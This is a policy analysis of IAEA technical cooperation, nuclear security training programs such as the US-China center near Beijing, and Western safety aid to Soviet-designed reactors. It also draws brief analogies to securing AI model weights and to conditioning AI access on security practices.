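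GAO also found that neither the State Department nor the IAEA tried systematically to limit how much help went to countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria together received more than $55 million from 1997 through 2007, or about $5 million a year. In 2024 the same four countries received about €3 million, roughly half of it as their share of regional projects.

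The IAEA's board has sometimes approved a project while the recipient was under investigation. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been an undeclared reactor. In November 2008, with the inquiry still open, the board approved a study of where Syria might build a nuclear power plant. The United States and several allies objected, but many developing countries argued that nobody had yet proved anything against Syria. In June 2025 IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the board that a new Syrian government had agreed to give inspectors immediate access to the relevant sites. He had also signed an agreement to help the country with food and cancer care.

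Reform since the audit has mostly concerned the quality of projects. Aloise testified to a House committee in 2011 (*Nuclear Nonproliferation*) that GAO's recommendations still needed more progress, but that the vast majority of projects had not involved sensitive materials or technology. Governments now submit full project designs through an online platform, which the IAEA upgraded for the 2028–29 program. A reviewer with access to these designs can learn much more about a project than from its title alone.

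Outside governments still have little time to review projects, though. A government that received documents for 452 projects on October 1 and had to be ready by mid-November would need to read about more than a dozen projects every working day. Further reform also needs the recipients' consent, and the G-77 considers the present screening criteria, which date from 1979, sufficient and effective. Even the EU, which includes several of the largest donors, supports the program's "non-discriminatory nature". Treating all recipients alike is fair, but screening on that basis is unlikely to identify many risky projects.

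### What Brown and Kaplow found

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow assembled a dataset of technical cooperation projects since 1972 and examined whether states that received help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They expected this effect only from projects that make a weapons program cheaper. They therefore looked at fuel-cycle projects separately from others, such as tsetse fly control, because an enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb.

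They found that fuel-cycle help was a factor in states' decisions to seek nuclear weapons. They call the effect both statistically significant (unlikely to arise by chance alone) and substantively significant (large enough to matter). The result concerns a small part of the IAEA's work, and it gives no reason to suspect that supporting a cancer clinic or training radiation inspectors has the same effect.

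A rare event can become much more likely and still be rare. If, to use invented numbers, fuel-cycle help raised the chance of starting a weapons program from 0.2% to 1% a year, about 10% of recipients would start one over ten years instead of 2%. That would be a serious result for a program meant to prevent proliferation, but about nine out of ten recipients would still have used the help as they said they would.

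Any estimate is also fragile because weapons programs are rare. Only about ten states have started to seek nuclear weapons since 1972, and scholars disagree about the starting dates because the decisions were secret. If a researcher changes one state's starting date by five years, an IAEA project that seemed to come before the decision may come after it.

### Three ways that help could matter

Brown and Kaplow describe three ways technical cooperation could lead to a weapons program: through resources, hands-on knowledge and contacts. They illustrate these with uranium projects in North Korea and Pakistan.

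Uranium is the clearest example of a resource. Help with prospecting for it can free a government from outside control without teaching it anything about bombs. A country that imports uranium usually has to promise the seller that it will use it peacefully and accept inspections, and a country that can mine its own avoids these conditions. This mattered to Pakistan, which lost its Canadian supply of reactor fuel in the 1970s because it would not accept stricter controls.

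Money is a much less likely explanation. A typical TC project cost about $128,000 a year in 2010, while Acton estimates that a meaningful enrichment capability costs a few hundred million dollars or more. Even if a TC project freed its full $128,000 for a weapons program, that would cover less than a tenth of one percent of the cost. The concern that aid frees money for weapons was reasonable when the United States was scrapping Russian missiles, but it can explain very little here.

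Fellowships and visiting experts pass on hands-on knowledge. A chemist who has spent six months extracting uranium from ore in a foreign laboratory knows which steps usually go wrong and how to fix them, and can use that knowledge on ore meant for a weapons program.

The contacts people make through IAEA technical cooperation last longer than the projects. Someone who has attended IAEA courses knows which firm makes a good pump and which retired engineer takes consulting work. A government that later needs something it cannot buy openly can start with those names.

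North Korea belonged to the IAEA for two decades and left in 1994, during a dispute over inspections of its plutonium. The agency's accounts still list it as a former member that owes $39,712 for technical assistance.

### Would these states have sought weapons anyway?

The main objection to the statistical finding is that states that already want nuclear weapons have good reason to ask for help with uranium. An invented example shows how misleading the pattern could be. Suppose that 10 of 100 states secretly want a bomb, that 8 of them ask for fuel-cycle help, and that 18 of the other 90 also ask for it, for ordinary reasons. Suppose also that half of the states that want a bomb start a program, and that the help has no effect on their decision.

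| Group | States | Start a weapons program | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received fuel-cycle help | 26 | 4 | 15.4% |
| Did not receive it | 74 | 1 | 1.4% |

Recipients look about eleven times more likely than non-recipients to seek weapons, even though the help had no effect. Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing states with similar wealth, enemies and alliances. But the data cannot include a leader's private intentions, which may cause both the request for help and the weapons program.

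Separating fuel-cycle projects from the rest helps guard against some errors. If recipients differed from other states only in being richer or having more scientists, that difference would probably show up in medical and farm projects too. But the separation does not account for governments that ask for uranium help because they want uranium for a bomb.

Suppliers can create the opposite bias by refusing suspicious customers. The states most likely to seek weapons then get less help, which makes help look safer than it is. This bias is probably small for TC because the screening was so weak. The government's motives for requesting help are therefore the bigger source of bias.

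It also matters whether TC leads a government to start a weapons program or helps it continue one. A government that is already running a secret program may ask the IAEA for help with the parts it finds difficult. TC did not tempt that government into starting the program, but it may still have saved the program time. For policy, that is nearly as bad as tempting a government to start one, but the remedy is different. A donor worried about temptation would limit fuel-cycle help to everyone, while one worried about existing programs would do better to improve its intelligence on particular states.

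### The wider dispute over civil nuclear aid

Brown and Kaplow joined a debate that began in the 1960s. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, traces it to Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter, American strategists who saw little difference between civilian and military nuclear technology. More people agreed with them after India's 1974 nuclear explosion, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research.

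Scholars who think nuclear aid spreads weapons disagree about which kinds do. Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) blames sensitive assistance, such as help with plants for separating plutonium. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* (2012) argues that routine civil cooperation also makes a weapons program more likely because it lowers the expected cost of a bomb, especially in states that face military threats, whose leaders see a use for one. The 1977 conditions on TC cover approximately the right technologies if Kroenig is right, but they are much too narrow if Fuhrmann is. Brown and Kaplow's result supports Fuhrmann on this point.

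Philipp Bleek used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a state takes a step in a given year if it has not already taken it. According to Hymans, the models supported neither Kroenig nor Fuhrmann, and in some of them states that received more civil aid were significantly less likely to acquire weapons. Bleek did not believe that aid could have this effect and suspected that some missing factor explained it. He may have been right, but a missing factor could also explain the results of the studies that found a harmful effect.

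Later work has added to the doubts. Mark Bell's *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) tested many of the factors proposed in statistical studies and found that few reliably predicted which states seek weapons. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that states with nuclear power programs were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb. Miller argues that a power program makes a bomb technically easier to build, but also attracts foreign attention and gives a government more to lose from sanctions. Neither study directly tests the effect of TC, which also goes to many countries with no power reactors.

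### Yugoslavia's scientists

Hymans suggests that aid might slow a weapons program because foreign contacts make it harder for a government to hold on to talented people. Building a bomb requires such people to spend years on secret work that much of the world condemns. Hymans therefore objects to what he calls the "give-get" model, in which the recipient simply gets whatever the donor gives.

He borrows a theory from the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that people unhappy with an organization can leave it (exit), complain (voice) or stay and put up with it (loyalty). A physicist who has only worked in one state laboratory has little choice but loyalty. After two years in Paris, the same physicist has friends abroad who may offer a job, and can leave or use the possibility of leaving to argue for different research.

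Yugoslavia under Josip Broz Tito is a hard test for this theory. It received generous help from the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe when there were few controls, so if aid leads to nuclear weapons, it should have done so there. Instead, by Hymans's account, scientists with foreign ties argued with the regime or left, which hastened the nuclear program's collapse. The United States later paid Russian weapons scientists to stay at home because it feared whom they might work for abroad, but in Yugoslavia's case, emigration to the West was probably good for nonproliferation.

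One case can show that aid sometimes fails to produce a bomb, but not how often. Tito's government had other problems, including limited money and changing views about whether it wanted the weapon. India's scientists also trained abroad and could have left, yet enough of them stayed to build a bomb. Hymans claims only that aid has helped some states and held back others.

Alexander Montgomery's *Stop Helping Me* (2013) similarly argues that nuclear assistance can impede a program. Foreign suppliers often deliver equipment without the tacit knowledge needed to run it. A government may then spend years trying to make an imported design work when its own engineers would have learned more by building something simpler.

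Aid can do lasting harm even where the weapons program fails. The Soviet Union supplied highly enriched uranium as fuel for a research reactor at Vinča, near Belgrade. In 2002, long after Yugoslavia had given up its nuclear ambitions, an international team removed 48 kilograms of it, potentially enough for two bombs. By then the main danger was theft. Hymans himself calls exports of such fuel the most obvious excess of Atoms for Peace.

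These findings conflict less than they seem to. Brown and Kaplow studied decisions to seek weapons, while Hymans and Montgomery studied the ability to build them. Fuel-cycle help could tempt more governments to start weapons programs and also leave many of them with programs that fail. Even the failed programs would be dangerous, because neighbors react to a weapons program long before it produces a bomb.

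### Aid as leverage

Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues in *Supply to Deny* (2020) that a supplier can use civil nuclear aid to persuade states to accept nonproliferation commitments, and that a state that depends on the aid has something to lose if it breaks them. In the mid-1970s, for example, South Korea planned to buy a plant from France that could separate plutonium. The United States threatened to withhold support for South Korea's nuclear power program, among other things, and South Korea dropped the purchase.

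Technical cooperation gives the IAEA much less leverage than a reactor sale gives a supplier. The 2024 technical cooperation budget averaged about €900,000 for each of the 151 participating countries and territories. No government that believed its survival depended on a bomb would give up the bomb for that amount. The G-77's opposition to conditions weakens the leverage further, because without conditions the IAEA cannot threaten to withhold aid.

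The UN Security Council can restrict technical cooperation when the IAEA's own members won't. In December 2006 it limited the agency's help for Iran mainly to food, agriculture, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes, and the IAEA then suspended more than twenty projects in whole or in part. Iran continued to enrich uranium. The restriction was a small part of the sanctions on Iran, so its failure to stop enrichment is weak evidence about whether leverage works when a supplier has more to withhold.

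### Where safety help comes with the technology

Most IAEA technical cooperation transfers nuclear technology itself, so the dispute over fuel-cycle projects is mainly evidence about sharing technology. It is relevant to safety know-how only where a recipient gets the technology and the know-how together.

In 2006, Iran asked the IAEA for help in meeting safety standards at a heavy-water reactor it was building at Arak. Once running, the reactor could have produced enough plutonium for a bomb or two a year. The IAEA's board set the request aside that November and let Iran's other projects go ahead. Opponents argued that safety advice would also help Iran finish the reactor and make it look legitimate. The argument for helping was that Iran would build the reactor anyway, and that people living nearby would be safer if it met international standards.

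Construction continued for years after the board's refusal. Iran removed the reactor's core under the 2015 nuclear agreement, before the reactor had ever operated. The refusal therefore turned out not to reduce safety, but the board could not have known that in 2006. A month after the refusal, the Security Council listed safety among the acceptable purposes for help to Iran. The two decisions are consistent only if "safety" covers both a course for hospital technicians and advice to the builders of a plutonium-producing reactor, which carry very different risks.

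Yugoslavia received help that was more purely about safety. In October 1958 a reactor at Vinča went out of control and exposed six people to high doses of radiation, killing one. In 1960 the IAEA organized an experiment in which scientists ran the reactor again, with dummies in place of the victims, to work out how much radiation each person had received. The results helped doctors everywhere understand radiation injuries. Yugoslavia had been interested in making a bomb, but the results were of no obvious use for that.

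The IAEA also uses technology as a reward for safety. Under its rule on radiation sources, a country that wants a radiotherapy machine must first set up basic radiation protection. The IAEA deliberately increases the country's capability and gets a safer user in return. Recipients accept this condition for radiation sources, but the G-77 says nuclear security should not be a precondition for technical cooperation.

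AI developers could offer a similar exchange, giving a foreign company or government access to a strong model or computing time if it first adopts certain tests and security rules. Brown and Kaplow's finding suggests that the donor should closely examine the specific service it offers, since a small, specialized part of a largely harmless program may carry most of the risk. The developer would keep its leverage only over customers who use the model over the internet, because it can cut them off, much as a supplier can stop sending reactor fuel.

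## Training other states to protect nuclear material

IAEA technical cooperation mostly spreads nuclear technology, but the agency also helps states guard the nuclear material they already have. The United States and several other governments also provide this help, which officials call nuclear security capacity building. It is the closest nuclear parallel to teaching an AI company how to protect its models from theft.

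### What the courses teach

Courses on physical protection cover fences, sensors, vaults and guards. The central idea, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Chinese nuclear security center opens with help from Sandia Labs*, is that a theft should take longer than the guards need to stop it.

Suppose that intruders who have crossed a fence need 40 seconds to reach a building, 120 to break in, 180 to open the vault and 60 to load the material. That is 400 seconds in total, and the guards arrive 300 seconds after an alarm. If a sensor on the fence raises the alarm, the guards get there with 100 seconds to spare. If that sensor is broken and the first alarm sounds when the intruders start on the vault, they need only 240 more seconds, and they escape. A stronger outer door would not have helped, because delaying intruders only helps the guards after an alarm has been raised.

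An employee with a key can skip most of these steps. Insiders have played a role in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage, according to NTI (2026). In 2014 someone sabotaged the Doel nuclear power plant in Belgium, shutting down a reactor and causing about €30 million in damage. After seven years, investigators were sure an insider had done it but could not charge anyone. Courses therefore also cover how to screen staff, keep accounts of material so that losses are noticed, and get people to report colleagues who behave oddly.

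Other courses cover what to do after nuclear material has been stolen. They teach customs officers to find smuggled material with radiation detectors, and they teach laboratory staff to work out where seized material came from.

### Which parts could help a bomb program

A state that wants a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, a working design, and engineers who can build it. Border detectors, background checks and guards who respond quickly to alarms provide none of these.

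Measurement is more dual-use. In destructive analysis, chemists dissolve a small sample of nuclear material and measure exactly which isotopes it contains, often with a mass spectrometer. Accountants need this to check the records, and weapons engineers need it to check whether uranium is enriched enough for a bomb. *U.S. – China Collaboration to Standup Destructive Analysis Laboratories and Training Modules* (Giaquinto, Hexel and colleagues, 2017) describes American help in setting up such laboratories in Beijing. China had been making bomb material since the 1960s, so it gained little that mattered for weapons. A trainee from a state without nuclear weapons could gain more, though the state would still need an enrichment plant to make bomb-grade uranium.

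The other exception is knowledge of how to beat defenses. To find the weak point in the example above, an assessor has to write down how long each barrier lasts and which sensors fail, and a thief could use that list to plan a robbery. The recipient government already controls the material, so the greater danger is that a trainee sells the list or a thief steals it. Teachers can reduce the danger by using invented sites. The IAEA's course on insiders uses a three-dimensional model of an imaginary nuclear facility.

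Risk compensation is also possible, since a government that trusts its guards may keep material it would otherwise have given up. Stocks of weapons-usable material are growing in several countries, mostly where plants separate plutonium from spent fuel, but energy policy and weapons programs explain this much better than training does. Still, good guards are a poor substitute for smaller stocks, and a donor that pays only for guards may make it easier for a government to put off giving up material.

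### Missions, courses and money

The IAEA works only at a state's request. On an advisory mission, a team of foreign experts reviews the country's rules, usually visits sites and recommends changes. IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025* (2025) gives these totals to the end of 2024:

| Form of help | Purpose | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Physical protection missions | Review how a state guards material and facilities | 108 missions in 63 states since 1996 |
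| Nuclear security advisory missions | Review how a state finds and deals with material outside its control | 88 missions in 72 states since 2002 |
| Radioactive source missions | Review the rules for safe and secure use of radioactive sources | 13 missions since 2022 |
| National security plans | Agree what a state needs and in what order | Approved plans in 93 states |
| Training | Courses, workshops and schools | 8,760 participants from 186 countries, 2022–2024 |

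The IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund, which depends on voluntary contributions, had €28 million to spend in 2024, equal to about a fifth of the agency's technical cooperation budget. Its donors include China and Pakistan. Pakistan once received American fences in secret and now also hosts international courses at its own center. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) mentions a course on designing protection systems that the agency held in Russia in July 2024, more than two years into the full-scale war in Ukraine.

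Much of this grew out of four Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016, which President Obama started. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), the summits brought the IAEA's security office more money and higher status, and more countries began requesting reviews. Several governments also promised to build "centers of excellence", national schools for the people who guard nuclear material. A network of these centers began in 2012 with 29 states and now includes 71. The IAEA opened its own training center near Vienna in October 2023.

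The United States has also worked with countries directly. By 2016 its nuclear security agency had held more than 50 training sessions and technical exchanges with China alone, according to ExchangeMonitor's *New Nuclear Security Training Center Opens in China*. In 2006 the United States and Russia founded a group to train countries to counter nuclear terrorism, which grew to 89 members before its work paused after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The United States and Romania have since set up a replacement with 63 members. It does not include Russia, China or India, which are among the countries with the most nuclear material to protect.

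### The center outside Beijing

The most ambitious American project of this kind with a rival is a nuclear security center in Fangshan, a district on the edge of Beijing. Presidents Obama and Hu Jintao agreed in January 2011 to build it, and it opened in March 2016. China paid 65% of the cost and the United States 35%, according to China Daily (2016). The center can train about 2,000 people a year from China and the rest of the Asia-Pacific region, according to Xinhua's *China-US nuclear security center goes online* (2016).

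Four American national laboratories and a Pentagon agency contributed equipment and advice. Sandia advised on a mock plant for processing nuclear material, where trainees can practice on a complete protection system with nothing dangerous inside. *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (Pregenzer, 2011), written before construction began, explained that the plans also included test grounds for sensors and barriers, modeled largely on Sandia's own. The analytical laboratories received American equipment, including a mass spectrometer, and China added its own devices.

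China's State Nuclear Security Technology Center was responsible for building the site and still runs it. This gave the United States little control, but it also meant the site did not need American money or staff to stay open.

The cooperation was officially civilian. The Belfer Center's *Towards Deeper U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation*, written around the time of the opening, praised progress in every area "except the one that arguably matters most: the military sector." Pregenzer pointed out that the same principles apply to military sites and proposed exchanges on guarding weapons as a next step. Washington would welcome better security at those sites but, as with the exchanges of the 1990s, cannot tell how much staff there have learned from their civilian counterparts.

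### Six workshops without hardware

While the center was being built, Stanford University ran a smaller program with the strategic studies branch of China's nuclear weapons academy, whose contacts with American laboratories had collapsed after the Cox report. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes six workshops in Beijing between 2014 and 2019.

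The organizers knew that American officials worried about giving away technology. They largely avoided the problem by discussing what a security system has to do instead of how to build one. For example, they discussed which attackers a port should expect and how many smugglers a detector must catch to be worth its cost. Brandt and Hecker reasoned that China could already build whatever equipment it wanted, so sharing American designs would have added risk without much benefit.

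In August 2016 young specialists from both countries invented plots in which terrorists obtained radioactive material and spread it over a city. In December 2017 another group received several of these plots and different sets of radiation detectors, and worked out which set would have stopped the attackers. The exercises involved sensitive knowledge about how to get past a defense, but the region and the city were fictional. The last two workshops dealt with North Korea's weapons program and how to verify its dismantling.

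The COVID-19 pandemic stopped the program in early 2020. Brandt and Hecker say that success in such work is hard to measure. As evidence, they cite good attendance, endorsements from Chinese colleagues and the new bureaucratic channels those colleagues created to keep the work going. This suggests that the participants valued the meetings, but not whether any Chinese port now has better detectors.

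Official cooperation has since broken down as well, leaving only a "Track II" dialogue, in which experts meet without speaking for their governments. NTI has held it several times since 2018 with a Chinese arms control association and the agency that runs the Beijing center. In July 2026 the participants met at the center and discussed small modular reactors, attacks on nuclear plants in wartime and the use of AI in nuclear security. According to Thorpe, a fellow at NTI, they agreed that people should stay involved wherever a nuclear facility uses AI to make decisions, and that the IAEA should have the money and authority to govern such uses.

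These are sensible positions, but the people who agreed on them can't pay for a detector or open a site to visitors. The dialogue's main value is probably that specialists on both sides still know whom to call. The United States has meanwhile lost an easy way to find out what the center teaches and to whom, but it still benefits from any safety the center produces, which may be most of what it paid for.

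### Does the training work?

Trainee satisfaction is the easiest result to measure, and it is high. The IAEA's courses averaged 4.74 out of 5 in 2024, after 4.76 and 4.75 in the two years before. Ratings this high and steady are little help in identifying which courses are useful. The agency also tests knowledge before and after some courses and surveys trainees six months later. Trainees reported that they could use what they had learned and that practical exercises helped more than lectures. These reports are better evidence than the ratings, although people whose employers sent them abroad for a course have some reason to call it useful.

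NTI's Nuclear Security Index scores countries from 0 to 100, largely on their laws, regulations and treaty commitments, using public information that governments can check. NTI (2026) finds that of 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities, only 26 require staff to report suspicious behavior, and only 21 hold yearly exercises in which a site's guards practice with the police or army. It also finds that progress on strengthening regulators and technical institutions has stopped.

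That is a poor result after three decades of missions and courses, but it is weak evidence against them. Countries might have slipped further without help, and a course for guards cannot make a parliament pass a law. The index also measures skill poorly. The United States, the leading donor, had the largest fall in the index's history, mainly because its nuclear regulator has lost independence, not because its guards became less skilled.

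Incident records should be a closer measure of what donors care about. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA's database held 4,626 reports from 1993 to the end of 2025, and 359 of them had a confirmed or likely connection with trafficking or malicious use. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA report* (2026) counts 730 thefts or attempted thefts of radioactive material, more than half of them during transport. Most cases in the database involve industrial or medical sources, not material for a bomb.

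States report to the database voluntarily, and training affects how much they notice. Suppose a country has ten thefts a year and detects 20% of them, so it reports two. Training then cuts thefts to six a year and raises detection to 40%. The country now reports an average of 2.4 thefts a year, a 20% increase, even though thefts have fallen by 40%.

Even with perfect reporting, serious thefts are so rare that it would be hard to tell whether training works. Suppose 50 facilities have trained guards and 50 don't. Each untrained facility has a 0.1% chance of losing bomb material in a given year, and training halves that chance. After ten years, there is a 47% chance that neither group has lost any, and only about a one-in-three chance that the untrained group has had more thefts than the trained one. So a donor could halve the risk for a decade and probably still be unable to show that its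 program was better than a useless one.

A better method is to stage an attack in which mock intruders try to reach the facility's vault. Staff learn within an hour whether the defenses work. But a real thief could use the results to choose where to go, so governments keep them secret. As a result, the donors who pay for nuclear security training cannot see most of the best evidence about it.

### After the donors leave

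Independent auditors have at least been able to check whether equipment works. In 2001 GAO described a Russian facility where the gate to a building with nuclear material was open and unguarded. A year later it reported that about half the radiation monitors the United States had given to another former Soviet country had never gone into service or no longer worked. Officials there said they had received more monitors than they could use.

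Donors like to pay for equipment because it is visible and they only have to buy it once, but keeping it running costs money every year. Detectors drift and need calibration, and guards soon learn to ignore a sensor that gives false alarms all night. This happens in rich countries too. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee and reached the wall of the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. One camera that should have shown them had been broken for months, and the guards were used to false alarms.

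Countries also lose skills when trained staff change jobs. If a country trains 100 specialists and 15% of those remaining leave each year, only about 44 are left after five years. The IAEA has responded with courses that train instructors, so that countries can train their own replacements, and with courses on maintaining handheld detectors. The Beijing center has less of a problem than most because China can afford it and has a growing nuclear industry that supplies students. A small country with one research reactor and a few radioactive sources in hospitals may never have enough staff to justify a training center.

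### Guarding model weights

Training an AI company to guard its weights would have the same appeal. It would keep a dangerous asset from third parties while doing little to make the asset more capable. The principle about time also applies. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte and a thief inside the network can send out ten gigabits a second. The theft takes about 13 minutes. If the company limits outgoing traffic from those machines to ten gigabytes a day, the theft takes 100 days, which gives somebody a good chance of noticing. As with the vault, the delay helps only if somebody is watching the traffic.

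The part of nuclear training that deals with stolen material has no real equivalent for AI, because a stolen model is ready to use and customs posts cannot catch it. Protection therefore depends entirely on preventing the first copy. Training a company to protect its model weights is also pointless if it intends to publish them.

Finding weak points is also more sensitive in AI, because the donor country's spies may be among those trying to break in. The Stanford approach, which uses invented targets and shared requirements, would suit both sides better than joint inspections of real systems.

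The harder objection is that good security also keeps out people who ought to know what happens inside. A fence that stops thieves can also hide what a government is doing, but IAEA inspectors have a legal right to enter declared civilian plants in states that have accepted inspections. No international inspectors have a comparable right in AI. Outsiders learn about a company's unreleased models largely from what it chooses to publish and from employees who talk. Screening staff and encouraging them to report suspicious colleagues would help catch whistleblowers as well as thieves.

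A donor should probably accept this drawback if it mainly fears criminals. If it mainly fears a secret program in the recipient country, it has more reason to hesitate or to ask for something in return, such as access for outside evaluators or a protected way for staff to report dangers.

With AI, a donor can find out whether its training worked through a test that nobody can run with plutonium. A company can put a worthless file the same size as its model weights on its servers and pay experts to try to steal it, as often as every month.

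## Civil reactors: safety aid, peer review and sanctions

Thefts of nuclear material are so rare that donors can hardly tell whether their training prevents any. Civil power reactors offer somewhat better evidence, because minor failures are common, the worst accidents are hard to hide, and foreign engineers have worked on these plants for decades. Much of that work followed the April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, which spread radioactive material across Eastern Europe and Scandinavia.

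### What the donors sent

GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1994) counts 58 Soviet-designed power reactors in the former Soviet Union and in central and eastern Europe. Western experts thought that 25 of them fell well below accepted standards and could not be upgraded at a reasonable cost. Fifteen were RBMKs, the type that exploded at Chernobyl, and ten were VVER 440 Model 230s, an early design cooled by pressurized water. Both types lacked a containment structure, the steel-lined concrete dome that holds in radioactive material after an accident. They also had poor fire protection and weak emergency cooling.

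In July 1992 the G-7, the group of major industrialized nations, agreed on an emergency plan. Donors would train operators, strengthen national regulators and make quick repairs to the worst reactors, which were supposed to close once they could be replaced. By May 1994 donors had pledged about $785 million but had completed projects worth only $57 million, partly because Western contractors feared liability if a plant they had worked on had an accident. By late 1999 contributions had reached about $1.9 billion, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2000). The United States gave $545 million of this.

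The American program trained more than 6,000 operators and installed seven control-room simulators. At Ukraine's Khmelnytskyy plant, staff had learned only from books until a full-size replica of the control room arrived in 1998. An official there told GAO that practice on it later helped operators handle an incident without a shutdown, saving about $600,000 in electricity sales. But simpler needs went unmet. In 1999 Ukraine still lacked about 2,000 metal fire doors and could not pay for them, although more than 100 fires had broken out in Soviet nuclear plants between 1980 and 1988. Meanwhile, the Department of Energy had budgeted over $16 million for research centers and a laboratory that, in GAO's view, did little for reactor safety.

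Experts from 32 countries and international organizations concluded in 1999 that safety had improved, most of all in Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, and least in Russia. They had few figures to judge by, because the plants had only recently begun to keep standard performance records. Some operators instead offered probabilistic risk assessments, which estimate how often a chain of failures would lead to an accident. Lithuanian officials quoted the final number from one to show how much safer an RBMK reactor had become. Several American experts considered this misleading, since the number depends heavily on the input data and the depth of the analysis. Such an assessment is better for finding a plant's weak points than for proving how safe it is.

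No Soviet-designed power reactor has since had an accident on Chernobyl's scale, but this is weak evidence that the aid worked. If each of the 25 worst reactors had a 0.1% chance of a severe accident every year, the chance of no such accident over 15 years would be 69% even without aid, and 83% if aid halved the risk.

### Did the aid keep bad reactors running?

GAO warned in 1994 that safety aid might encourage countries to keep running the worst reactors unless those countries had committed to closing them. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1996) reported that none of these reactors had closed and that Armenia had restarted one. By 2000, experts from Austria, Finland, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the IAEA had told GAO that the aid was having this effect. In May 1999, Russia's economy minister had written to thank the donors for helping to modernize Russian plants, including the ones the donors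 wanted closed.

This is close to risk compensation, except that the added danger comes from extra years of operation. Aid that halves a reactor's yearly risk leaves the total risk unchanged if it also doubles the reactor's remaining life.

The donors tried to withhold anything that would extend a reactor's life, which sometimes blocked real safety improvements. In June 1999, for example, the Department of Energy refused to replace a main steam isolation valve at a Russian Model 230 plant. Such a valve protects the plant in an accident by closing off the steam line if a pipe breaks, but the plant also needs a working one to stay in operation. The rule was hard to apply to know-how as well. The department spent about $8.5 million teaching Western maintenance methods to RBMK staff and argued that this included no parts that would prolong the reactors' lives, but a well-maintained reactor tends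 to last longer.

Most of these reactors would probably have kept running without help. In 1997 nuclear power supplied 47% of Ukraine's electricity and 83% of Lithuania's, and each plant employed thousands of people who had nowhere else to work. A 1993 study by the World Bank and other institutions put the cost of replacing the worst reactors at about $21 billion, eleven times what donors had given for safety by late 1999. An official at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which managed a joint donor fund, told GAO that its grants were too small to determine whether a country closed a reactor. They were probably also too small to keep one open, which weakens the critics' case too.

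The critics have a better case where a regulator will not extend a reactor's license without upgrades. In 2013 the EBRD lent Ukraine €300 million for reactor safety (Interfax-Ukraine, *Ukraine, EBRD sign EUR 300 m loan agreement to improve safety*, 2013). The campaign group Bankwatch objected that the technical director of Ukraine's nuclear company had publicly ruled out longer operation without the upgrades. The loan probably did prolong the reactors' lives, but Ukraine had already closed its last RBMK, and the donors had accepted from the start that the newer designs would run for longer.

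### Which plants closed

The table combines GAO's list of closure agreements in 2000 with what happened afterward. It covers 20 of the 25 worst reactors.

| Plant (reactors listed) | Help | Agreed closure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, Ukraine (1) | New emergency instructions; over $2 billion in loans and grants expected | 2000 | Closed in December 2000 |
| Ignalina, Lithuania (2) | $38 million for short-term safety work | One unit in 1998, unless relicensed | Closed in 2004 and 2009 |
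| Kozloduy, Bulgaria (4) | $28 million for safety upgrades | From 1998, if Bulgaria found other power | Two closed around the start of 2003, two in 2006 |
| Bohunice, Slovakia (2) | None tied to closure | 2006 and 2008 | Closed in 2006 and 2008 |
| Metsamor, Armenia (1) | Display of safety readings; possible $70 million loan for a gas plant | 2004 | Running in the mid-2020s |
| Kola, Russia (2) | $23 million for short-term upgrades | No date | Running in the mid-2020s |
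| Novovoronezh, Russia (2) | $24 million for short-term upgrades | No permits for one unit after 2002 | One closed in 2016 |
| Leningrad, Russia (4) | $32 million for upgrades | No date | Two closed, in 2018 and 2020 |
| Kursk, Russia (2) | None tied to the agreement | No date | Closed in 2021 and 2024 |

All eight reactors in Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia had closed by the end of 2009, while all eleven in Russia and Armenia were still in service. Both groups had received upgrades, so the upgrades cannot explain the difference. The obvious explanation is that the European Union made closure a condition of joining. According to the EBRD's *Ignalina photo gallery*, Lithuania agreed to close its two reactors early when it became a member. By the end of 2023, a fund for closing Bulgaria's Kozloduy units and softening the effect on the country's energy supply had received more than €1.2 billion,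 according to the EBRD, about forty times the original safety grant.

Earlier promises had failed because they included conditions that let the reactors keep running. Bulgaria agreed in 1993 to close its reactors if it had enough replacement power, which it could not afford to build. Lithuania promised to shut down one unit in 1998 unless its safety authority relicensed it, which the authority then did.

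Chernobyl's last reactor closed on time, but Ukraine wanted new capacity in return. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the EBRD approved a $215 million loan toward finishing two newer Ukrainian reactors, on condition that Chernobyl had closed for good. Safety could also be a reason to sell equipment. In 1994 the American export credit agency guaranteed a $317 million loan for the American reactor maker Westinghouse to fit Western technology to an unfinished Soviet-designed plant in the Czech Republic. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1995) explains that American officials saw a chance to make the reactors safer and gain more than $330 million in exports. Neighboring Austria worried about the plant's safety.

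### Engineers who review each other's plants

The companies that run reactors also organized to help each other. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded in 1989, links all 115 operators of nuclear power plants in 34 countries, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*. WANO's *Our history* attributes its founding to the view that an event at one plant affects every other plant.

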